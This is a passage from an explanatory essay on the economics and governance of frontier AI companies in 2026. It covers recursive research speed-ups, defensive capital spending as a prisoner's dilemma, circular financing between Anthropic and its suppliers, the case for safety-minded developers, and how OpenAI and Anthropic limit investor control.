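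Choosing which problems to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic replies that flashes of genius are rare in AI research and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude now does well. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, expects "a longer journey than Anthropic expects", and that other observers stress the wide gap between coding agents that people direct and a system that manages the whole effort. Both sides could be right, since a developer can work much faster without ever removing its researchers.

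### Why faster researchers may not mean much faster research

None of these measurements gives the speed of AI progress as a whole. Researchers developing a new model spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, and faster programming doesn't shorten the wait. If half the time goes on work that AI makes four times faster and the other half on waiting, the whole process takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original time, which makes research only 1.6 times faster.

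The same bottleneck limits the lead in the example of A and B. Suppose AI doubles the speed of the human half of the work with every generation but does not speed up the experiments. The generations then take 12 months, 9 months, 7.5 months and so on, but never less than six. A three-month lead therefore never exceeds half a generation.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that compute is already scarce. The company spent about $9.7 billion on compute for model research and development in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026). Its monthly spending was nearly 30 times what the 2023 deck proposed for its next model. In the third quarter it also bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which Rijo reports cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A company with chips to spare would be unlikely to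 pay that premium.

If compute limits how fast AI research advances, the company with the most chips may overtake the one that automated its research first. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead in June but warned that the lead "could be fleeting", since Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. However, better models can also help a developer do more with the compute it already has. If they make a training program run several times faster on the same chips, the developer can run several times as many experiments, at least until the easy savings run out.

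They probably will run out. The first example assumed that every generation needs the same amount of research, but discoveries tend to get harder to make as a field matures. Researchers who model the loop measure this with r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort behind it doubles. With research fully automated and the supply of chips fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 but slows down if r is below 1, even though AI does all the research.

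Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Treat each doubling as a generation and start again from 12 months and a three-month lead:

- At r = 1.2, each generation takes about 11% less time than the last. A needs four years to complete five generations, and is then only 0.4 of a generation ahead.
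- At r = 3.6, A completes five generations in 28 months and is a generation and a half ahead.
- At r = 0.4, each generation takes nearly three times as long as the last, and the lead shrinks.

A leader would pull far ahead only if r is near the top of the range, or if its lead is much longer than three months. Nobody has yet measured r in a laboratory run by AI.

### Leaks, lost leads and profits

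A and B also learned nothing from each other, which is unrealistic. Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Companies also publish papers. A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a comparable model, along with the method and the trained parameters, and open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders since. A leader could slow this down by keeping its best model for its own researchers, but it would give up sales of that model.

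Newcomers have caught up too. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year of Anthropic's pitch deck, and within about two years the company had a model close to the best, largely because it built a very big data centre very quickly.

The leaders have also changed places. OpenAI was well ahead when it released ChatGPT in 2022. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) describes Anthropic as a former underdog that had just passed OpenAI in valuation for the first time. Anthropic then struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, even though Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code. Mowshowitz attributes the struggles partly to users' dislike of several new Claude models.

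This record is evidence against the claim that a lead is already permanent, but it is weaker evidence about the future. In the first row of the table for A and B, the lead is the same whether or not research is about to accelerate, and a believer in the loop can reply that everything so far corresponds to that row. The 2023 deck was also about the cycles after 2025 and 2026, which are only now beginning.

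Even a lasting technical lead might not be profitable. Garfinkle argues that AI could become a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price. A company that needs software to sort invoices has no use for a model five generations ahead if the one it already rents makes almost no mistakes. The leader would earn its extra profit from customers whose problems the second-best model can't solve, and it would need enough of them to pay for its compute.

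## The argument that sitting out costs more than overspending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI even if they don't expect it to replace most workers or one developer to win permanently. They own extremely profitable businesses, and AI threatens several of them. Someone who asks a chatbot which washing machine to buy may never see the search advertisements Google would have sold. A firm that wants the best AI tools may move all its computing to whichever cloud company offers them.

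Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a dramatically greater risk for Google than overinvesting, because the company could put surplus data centres to other uses. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw more risk in moving too slowly. By 2026 Pichai was putting more emphasis on customers Google couldn't yet serve. In February, Alphabet planned capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year, Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune, and Pichai told investors that Google had been "supply-constrained". Tom's Hardware also quotes him as saying the year's spending was made with "an eye towards the future".

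Executives have a personal reason to like this argument, since the alternative is to return the cash to shareholders. But outsiders also make it. In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from 2024, the investor David Cahn imagined owning the only AI company in the world. He would build slowly, because chips and models change quickly and a data centre designed today may soon have the wrong design. Cloud companies can't wait, because a competitor will take the land, electricity and equipment they leave. Cahn concluded that overbuilding "may be perfectly rational" for companies rich enough to survive the losses.

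### A game for two companies

Suppose two cloud companies, A and B, each decide whether to invest heavily in AI. The numbers are each company's profit after subtracting what it pays for any data centres and adding what they are worth afterwards.

| | B holds back | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10 each | A gets 2, B gets 14 |
| **A invests** | A gets 14, B gets 2 | 7 each |

If B waits, A gets 14 by investing and 10 by waiting. If B invests, A gets 7 by investing and 2 by waiting. A therefore does better by investing, whether or not B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both invest and get 7 each, although each would have got 10 if both had waited.

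In the patent race of the previous section, firms overspent to win a prize. Here most of the pressure comes from the 2, which is what remains of a company's old business if only its competitor invests. The result depends heavily on the numbers:

| Case | Both hold back | Invest alone | Hold back alone | Both invest | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 10 | 14 | 2 | 7 | Both invest, and both lose by it |
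| Strong demand adds 5 to the profit from investing | 10 | 19 | 2 | 12 | Both invest, and both gain |
| Lower resale value takes off 4.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Each does best by copying the other |
| Very low resale value takes off 6 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | Both hold back |
| The old business is fairly safe | 10 | 14 | 8 | 7 | Only one invests |

The companies spend the same amount in the first two rows. Heavy spending by large cloud companies is therefore weak evidence that they expect AI to pay well, since they would also spend heavily if they only feared being left behind.

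Two companies that play this game every year should be able to do better. If each holds back only as long as the other does, a company that stops holding back gains 4 once and then loses 3 in every later year, which leaves a patient company worse off. But an open agreement to hold back would probably break competition law. More than two companies are also competing, and OpenAI and xAI have no cloud or search business to protect, so they would gain little if everyone held back.

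Google's results look most like the second row. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that cloud revenue was up 82% on a year earlier and search revenue up 17%. The growth in search could mean that chatbots were never much of a threat or that Google's spending on its own AI answers fended them off, and the figures are consistent with both. According to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race*, analysts on the same call asked whether Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so investors apparently worry about too little progress as well as too much spending.

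Apple may be an example of the last row. It has spent far less than the cloud giants, and in January 2026 it agreed to base its AI features on Google's Gemini models. Apple mostly sells phones, and people still need one to talk to a chatbot.

### SpaceX rents its data centres to a rival

The argument that surplus data centres remain useful had a good test in 2026. Musk's company had built the Colossus data centres largely to train its own model, Grok. In May it agreed to rent much of that capacity to Anthropic, one of Grok's main competitors, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

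By October the two companies had enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what each of them had filed with the SEC:

| | June, from SpaceX | October, from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, from December |
| Total over the whole term | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give 90 days' notice | After three months | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

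Three months at the new rate would cost about $9.3 billion, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. But the $120.5 billion is a maximum. If either side gave notice at the first opportunity, both agreements would end by the end of May 2027, and Anthropic would have paid less than $19 billion from December on.

Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, which lets it take its chips back if Grok needs them. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was so scarce. The short term also protects Anthropic if its sales fall, but it lets a competitor withdraw a large part of Anthropic's compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that this could happen before Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's planned compute depends on suppliers' financing, buildings or permits, or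 is under cancellable contracts.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that the original rent would repay SpaceX's investment in under a month, but it uses a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which almost certainly leaves out the chips. At roughly $30,000 each, the 325,000 chips in the June contract would cost nearly $10 billion, or about eight months' rent. That is still a very quick return on a data centre, and SpaceX had capacity to spare.

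However, SpaceX found a tenant during a shortage. A company that regrets building data centres will probably do so when demand for AI is disappointing across the industry, and its competitors will then be trying to rent out theirs too. Resale value is therefore likely to be lowest when the defensive argument relies on it. Chips also lose their value within years as better ones appear, though buildings and power connections should keep some of theirs for decades.

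### Why suppliers finance their customers

Companies that sell chips and computing also invest in the developers that buy them. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) examined 972 investment relationships between AI companies from 2021 to 2025 for the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. In 16% of the deals between AI companies, the investor also traded with the company it invested in, and these deals made up 46% of the money. The 46% is somewhat too high, because the economists counted a whole funding round even if only one of its investors traded with the company. Where the two companies traded, the investor was the supplier in 64% of the relationships.

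A supplier has some advantages over a bank as a source of funding. It can see how intensively a customer uses its chips and how fast the customer's orders are growing, long before the customer publishes its accounts. It may also want to keep the customer from switching to another supplier.

High profit margins also reduce a supplier's risk when it invests in a customer. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on chips costing $3 billion to make. If the developer couldn't have bought the chips otherwise, the chipmaker has in effect paid $3 billion for $10 billion of shares, which can fall 70% before it loses money. If the developer would have bought the chips anyway, the shares cost the full $10 billion. Vendor financing is therefore most attractive to a supplier when its customers are short of money, which is also when it is riskiest. Lucent and other makers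 of telephone equipment lent heavily to new telecoms companies in the late 1990s and lost billions when those customers failed.

Nvidia does this on the largest scale. By July 2026 it held $99 billion of shares in its customers, up from about $7 billion a year earlier, according to *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis), an online map of these deals. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for chip rent at 9% interest, according to contracts described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so a loan would double in about eight years if Anthropic repaid none of it. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

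### Following the money between Anthropic and the cloud giants

Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026)). The money moves roughly as follows:

1. Amazon gives Anthropic cash, mostly in exchange for notes that it can convert into shares.
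2. Anthropic pays Amazon to use its data centres and chips.
3. Amazon offers Claude to its own cloud customers, which brings Anthropic sales and gives those customers a reason to stay with Amazon.
4. When new investors pay more for Anthropic's shares, Amazon records a profit on the shares and notes it already owns.

Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune (2026). Some of its notes convert at $2.09 a share, while the public paid $83. Amazon also sells its own Nova models, so it competes with Anthropic while profiting from Anthropic's success.

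Google and Microsoft have similar arrangements. The ownership figures below come from Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and the compute figures for Google and Microsoft come from the draft prospectus that Parekh describes in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit* (2026). The amended prospectus put Google's compute figure at $121.3 billion.

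| Company | Stake in Anthropic after the share sale | Compute Anthropic has agreed to buy | What it sells against Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7%, or 23.8% if it converts all its notes | At least $110 billion | Nova |
| Google | 13.7% | About $111 billion | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Part of November's $26 billion supplier purchase | About $31 billion | Its own models and OpenAI's |

Google's support also comes with conditions. Rijo found that Google could make $30 billion of further funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Google's $10 billion share purchase in November then reduced the amount Anthropic could still ask for to $10 billion, according to Zinner.

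These stakes are a hedge for the cloud giants. If customers prefer Claude to Gemini, Google loses some sales of its own model, but it earns money by renting computing power to Anthropic and owns nearly a seventh of the company. In the game, a company that held back while its rival invested would get 2, but if it owned 13.7% of that rival, it would get about 4 (2 + 13.7% of 14).

### Do circular deals inflate demand?

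Critics object that suppliers' money can make demand for AI look larger than it is. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, discusses the best-known example, in which Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI committed to filling data centres with Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI spends that investment on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales rise even if no outside customer wants more AI. Higher sales then support higher share prices, which help all the companies involved raise more money.

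The same links would spread losses. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose the value of its shares, a very large tenant and any money it was still owed, all at once. The BIS warned in a June 2026 report that companies often disclose the terms of these deals poorly, and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to several lenders (Quartz (2026)). Headlines can also overstate the sums involved. Francis notes that July reports put financing between Nvidia and OpenAI at $600 billion, but the guarantee signed in August was for $105 billion.

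For Anthropic, the reply is that customers now supply most of the cash. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, and investors covered the difference. By the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). About 80% of its revenue in the first half of that year came from businesses that pay for what they use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

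Anthropic's bank balance is even better evidence. Mowshowitz calculates that the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. Most of the investors' money could not have inflated anyone's sales, because Anthropic hadn't spent it. Amazon's $18 billion would also cover only about a sixth of what Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon.

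Some of those paying customers are start-ups that live on venture capital, so their demand could shrink if investors lost interest in AI. The reply is also much weaker for the years ahead. Kahn reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales but had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud services. Suppliers count these promises as future orders and build data centres to meet them. So although Anthropic's current revenue comes mostly from real outside demand, a good part of the industry's order book is based on forecast demand that customers haven't committed to. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so outsiders can't check whether the reply applies to it too.

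In *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, Cahn argued in 2024 that the cloud giants were taking on this risk for everybody else. Property developers, for example, would start building only after a cloud company signed a 15- or 20-year lease. He called the arrangement "fragile" because orders would fall all along the supply chain if the giants lost confidence.

### Investors who own several rivals

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. So has Coatue, which helped lead a $30 billion round for Anthropic in February 2026 and then a round for OpenAI in the autumn. In mid-2025, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* described each leading developer as having one very rich backer, which is no longer a good description.

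Venture funds traditionally avoided backing direct competitors, because an investor with a board seat sees confidential plans. In 2024 OpenAI asked its investors not to fund certain rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. But a fund that buys a small stake in a huge company usually gets no board seat, and it can't easily predict which developer will win.

Suppose there are five developers, each valued at $600 billion. One will be worth $5 trillion and the others nothing, and nobody can tell which. A fund that puts $100 million into one developer has a 20% chance of ending up with $833 million and an 80% chance of losing everything. A second fund that puts $20 million into each is certain to end up with $167 million. The average result is the same, but the second fund is sure to own a stake in the winner, so its return depends on how much the whole industry earns, regardless of which developer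 wins.

This changes what the investor should want from the companies. Someone who owns equal parts of A and B in the original game would prefer that neither raced, because the companies' combined profit is 20 if both hold back, 16 if one invests and 14 if both do. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found some evidence of such an effect in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), estimating that airline fares were 3–7% higher because the same funds owned competing airlines, though other economists dispute this.

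AI investors have much less power to slow their companies down. The suppliers' shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and its founders can outvote the public. The companies' stakes in each other are also too small to change whether they invest. If company A owned part of company B and counted its share of B's profit, it would still invest in the original game unless it owned more than half of B, and Google owns only 13.7% of Anthropic.

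Many of these investors may not want a slowdown anyway. An index fund that owns the developers usually owns Nvidia and Broadcom too, so part of what the developers overspend comes back to the fund as the chipmakers' profit.

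## The argument that careful developers should be at the frontier

The founders of the main frontier developers give a reason besides profit for building AI. They believe that powerful AI could be catastrophic and that someone will build it whatever they do, so people who take the danger seriously should be among the builders. Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" of this kind in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave.

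Investors can buy the shares without believing this argument, but it explains why people who expected AI to be extremely dangerous raised billions to build it and then tried to keep investors from controlling their companies.

### Four companies and their distrust of each other

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when there was no earlier AI company for them to distrust. The following year, Legg said he considered AI the number one risk of the century. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use of its technology.

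OpenAI was a response to that purchase. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with several others that December.

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left with a group of colleagues around the end of 2020 to start Anthropic. He has said that the group expected models to keep improving as they got larger, but thought that size alone would not make them safe. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that working for leaders with insincere motives only contributes to something bad.

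Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, accused it of becoming a closed company under Microsoft's influence. He registered xAI in March 2023, promising an AI that would seek the truth. That month he also signed an open letter asking all developers to pause training more powerful models for six months.

### What has to be true

The argument works only if AI is coming whether or not this company builds it, the company is safer than its rivals, and its arrival doesn't make those rivals much more dangerous.

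Suppose that one company will build the first AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and that the existing companies would have a 20% chance of causing one. A careful newcomer would have only a 10% chance, and it has a one-in-four chance of getting there first. Then:

overall risk = 25% × newcomer's risk + 75% × the others' risk

| Case | Newcomer's risk | Others' risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
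| The newcomer stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| It enters and the others carry on as before | 10% | 20% | 17.5% |
| It enters and the others copy its safeguards | 10% | 15% | 13.8% |
| It enters and the others hurry | 10% | 25% | 21.3% |
| Everyone hurries, including the newcomer | 20% | 25% | 23.8% |

These percentages are invented, but they show that the newcomer's effect on its rivals can easily matter more than its own caution. The rivals are three times as likely to build advanced AI first, so each percentage point of their risk counts three times as much as one of the newcomer's.

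The first row also holds only if somebody is certain to build the AI. If staying out left a one-in-five chance that nobody would, the risk in that row would be 16%, and entering would raise the risk even if the others carried on as before.

### Is AI coming anyway?

The assumption that someone will build advanced AI whatever any one developer does is much easier to believe in 2026 than in 2015. Several American and several Chinese companies now build models near the frontier, and if one of them stopped, its staff and chips would probably move to the others. When Altman wrote to Musk, DeepMind was the only large, well-funded laboratory openly trying to build general intelligence. OpenAI's founders helped create the competition that now makes their assumption look obvious.

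People have also held back from tempting technologies before. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace gives examples such as human cloning and the moratorium that biologists placed on some genetic engineering in the 1970s. AI is harder to hold back because it makes far more money and companies can improve it quietly. But even if someone will build advanced AI eventually, restraint could still delay it, and an extra decade could be very valuable to people trying to make AI safe.

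### Would a careful company change the outcome?

A company at the frontier can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, which outsiders often can't do. It can also decline to release a model. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance at the success ChatGPT had, but it probably slowed the wider race by only a few months.

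In 2026, Anthropic is less willing to slow down alone. Mowshowitz concluded from its prospectus that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This is understandable if a pause would let a less careful rival take the lead. It also means that a careful leader gains the world less time than the argument might suggest.

### Does a newcomer speed up the rest?

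Altman proposed OpenAI as an alternative to Google, but it almost certainly made Google move faster. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared a "code red", and a few months later Google merged its two main AI laboratories. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance.

Anthropic's effect is harder to separate from everyone else's. It said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. But it also competes with other developers for researchers, chips and customers. In the earlier example of Loury's patent race, going from two competitors to five cut the average wait for the discovery from ten months to six.

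### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

The critics' best argument is that, by this reasoning, anyone who trusts himself more than his rivals should build AI, and ambitious people usually do trust themselves more. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the general problem. For example, ten groups might each consider starting an AI company when a new one would in fact make things worse. If each group independently has a 20% chance of sincerely but wrongly believing it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

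Founders are also poor judges of their own case because they stand to gain so much. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each has pledged to give away 80% of that. The pledge is good evidence that they want more than money, but it would leave each with about $4 billion, and it doesn't reduce their power over the company.

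Anthropic replies that it can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to keep their customers, staff and reputations. Its main example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied the training of stronger models to stronger safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Substack, credits Anthropic with more or less inventing this type of policy. It also cites a critic who says employees repeatedly told him the policy "binds them to a mast", meaning that it commits them in advance to resist temptation. Anthropic has since loosened the policy.

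OpenAI published a similar policy three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish such policies, and in 2025 California made them compulsory for large developers, with Anthropic's support. The British government had also asked companies for their safety policies in 2023, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, but the spread of these policies is still the best evidence that one careful company can change what others do.

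Rivals copy the products too. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes software from a programmer's command line. OpenAI had a competing tool within two months and Google within four, both faster than they had copied the safety policy. A rival that publishes a similar policy may still be much less careful in practice.

The argument seems to be a better reason for Anthropic to keep going than for anyone to start another company. If Anthropic closed, the race would continue without its safety research or its influence on the rules. A new developer would add another competitor, and the existing ones already have safety policies they can copy.

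### How OpenAI tried to limit its investors

A careful company needs some way to stay careful once investors have put billions of dollars into it. When OpenAI created a company for investors in 2019, it put the original non-profit in charge and capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything beyond the caps would go to the non-profit. The cap for the first investors was so high that it would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, which its founders thought quite possible.

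The non-profit's directors also had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if it had collapsed. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

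People still disagree about the directors' reasons. Fortune reports that safety concerns were among them, while an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The directors lost despite having every formal power they needed, because the staff could quit and a rich partner was ready to hire them.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got a 26% stake. Suppose the old caps had added up to $500 billion. If OpenAI paid out $400 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the old rules but would now get $104 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the foundation would have received $4.5 trillion but would now get $1.3 trillion, plus any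 gain from its right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. The foundation is therefore better off under the new structure if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse off in the extreme case the cap was designed for.

Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company, under an agreement with California's attorney general. Its safety committee can also stop the release of a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Normally, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough.

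Many of the same people sit on the boards of both OpenAI's foundation and its company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

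None of this protects the directors from another staff revolt. OpenAI's latest valuation is more than fourteen times the one in the 2023 share sale, so employees may have even more to lose if the foundation stops an important release.

### What the Musk trial revealed

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that Altman "stole a charity". 

OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's case "sour grapes", Semafor reported. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the non-profit and the court to remove both men, according to Ruwitch (2026). He also asked the court to unwind the for-profit company.

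The most revealing evidence was the founders' private writing, much of which became public before the trial. In 2017, they agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing, and Musk wanted to own a majority of it and be chief executive. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who later founded Safe Superintelligence, objected in an email that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk's plan could make him the dictator. In the same email, they asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation. In his diary that year, Brockman wondered what would get him to $1 billion.

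These documents suggest that the founders' fear was sincere, since they expressed it in private. But each mostly feared someone else having control, and at least one was also thinking about his own fortune. *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), an Associated Press analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer, concluded that the trial had exposed the "flaws and outsize ambitions" of the few billionaires in charge of the technology.

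The three-week trial in Oakland ended on 18 May 2026. The nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jurors therefore never considered whether OpenAI's founders had misused his donations (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor of xAI, which he denied (The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*).

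### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has never capped its investors' profits. It has put about 5% of its shares, worth some $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund for public benefit, and it relies on voting rules to limit investors' power.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also consider the people the company affects. This legal status makes it harder for shareholders to sue when directors give up profit for safety. But the law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest, and a company can abandon the status, as xAI did in 2024.

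The stronger protection is in the shares, which come in five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1%, from a single share | No |
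| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few matters | No |

The trust is a group of up to five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its members choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later.

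The founders' share is newer. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The share gives the founders the power to elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose, and to decide nearly everything else that goes to a shareholder vote. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders control it.

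The trust has four board seats to the founders' three, but it doesn't fully control one of the four. If the trust picks someone new for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee. With employees' support, the founders could therefore keep a friendly director in the fourth seat and have a board majority. This is why Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

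The trust also had no majority on the board in October 2026. One of its four seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the share sale.

Even a full majority would give the trust only indirect power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against it or replace directors, but replacing directors might take too long. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule leaving such decisions to the board.

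The trustees' expertise matters too. The four in office are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trust will matter more as the founders leave, because their special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining. The board would then switch to staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

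Protecting directors from investors also makes it hard to remove directors who are wrong. Fortune compares these arrangements with the independent board that the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept after Unilever bought it. A dispute over that board's decisions led seven US states to sell almost $1 billion of pension fund investments in Unilever. The legal scholar Jesse Fried called the arrangement "ill-considered" because Unilever couldn't easily remove the people responsible.

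Ordinary Anthropic shareholders can vote, but the founders win any vote on which most of them agree. If they can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so public shareholders could then affect the result, although the founders own many Class A shares too. Shareholders can also sue if they think the directors have ignored the company's public purpose, but under Delaware law those suing must together own at least 2% of a listed company's shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. People whom Anthropic's AI might harm can't sue on these grounds unless they own shares.

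For most shareholders, the practical remedy is to sell. Buyers have often accepted terms like these. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. But the companies that investors most want to own can most easily refuse to share control, so this doesn't mean that weak voting rights improve a business.

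## Who pays for frontier AI now

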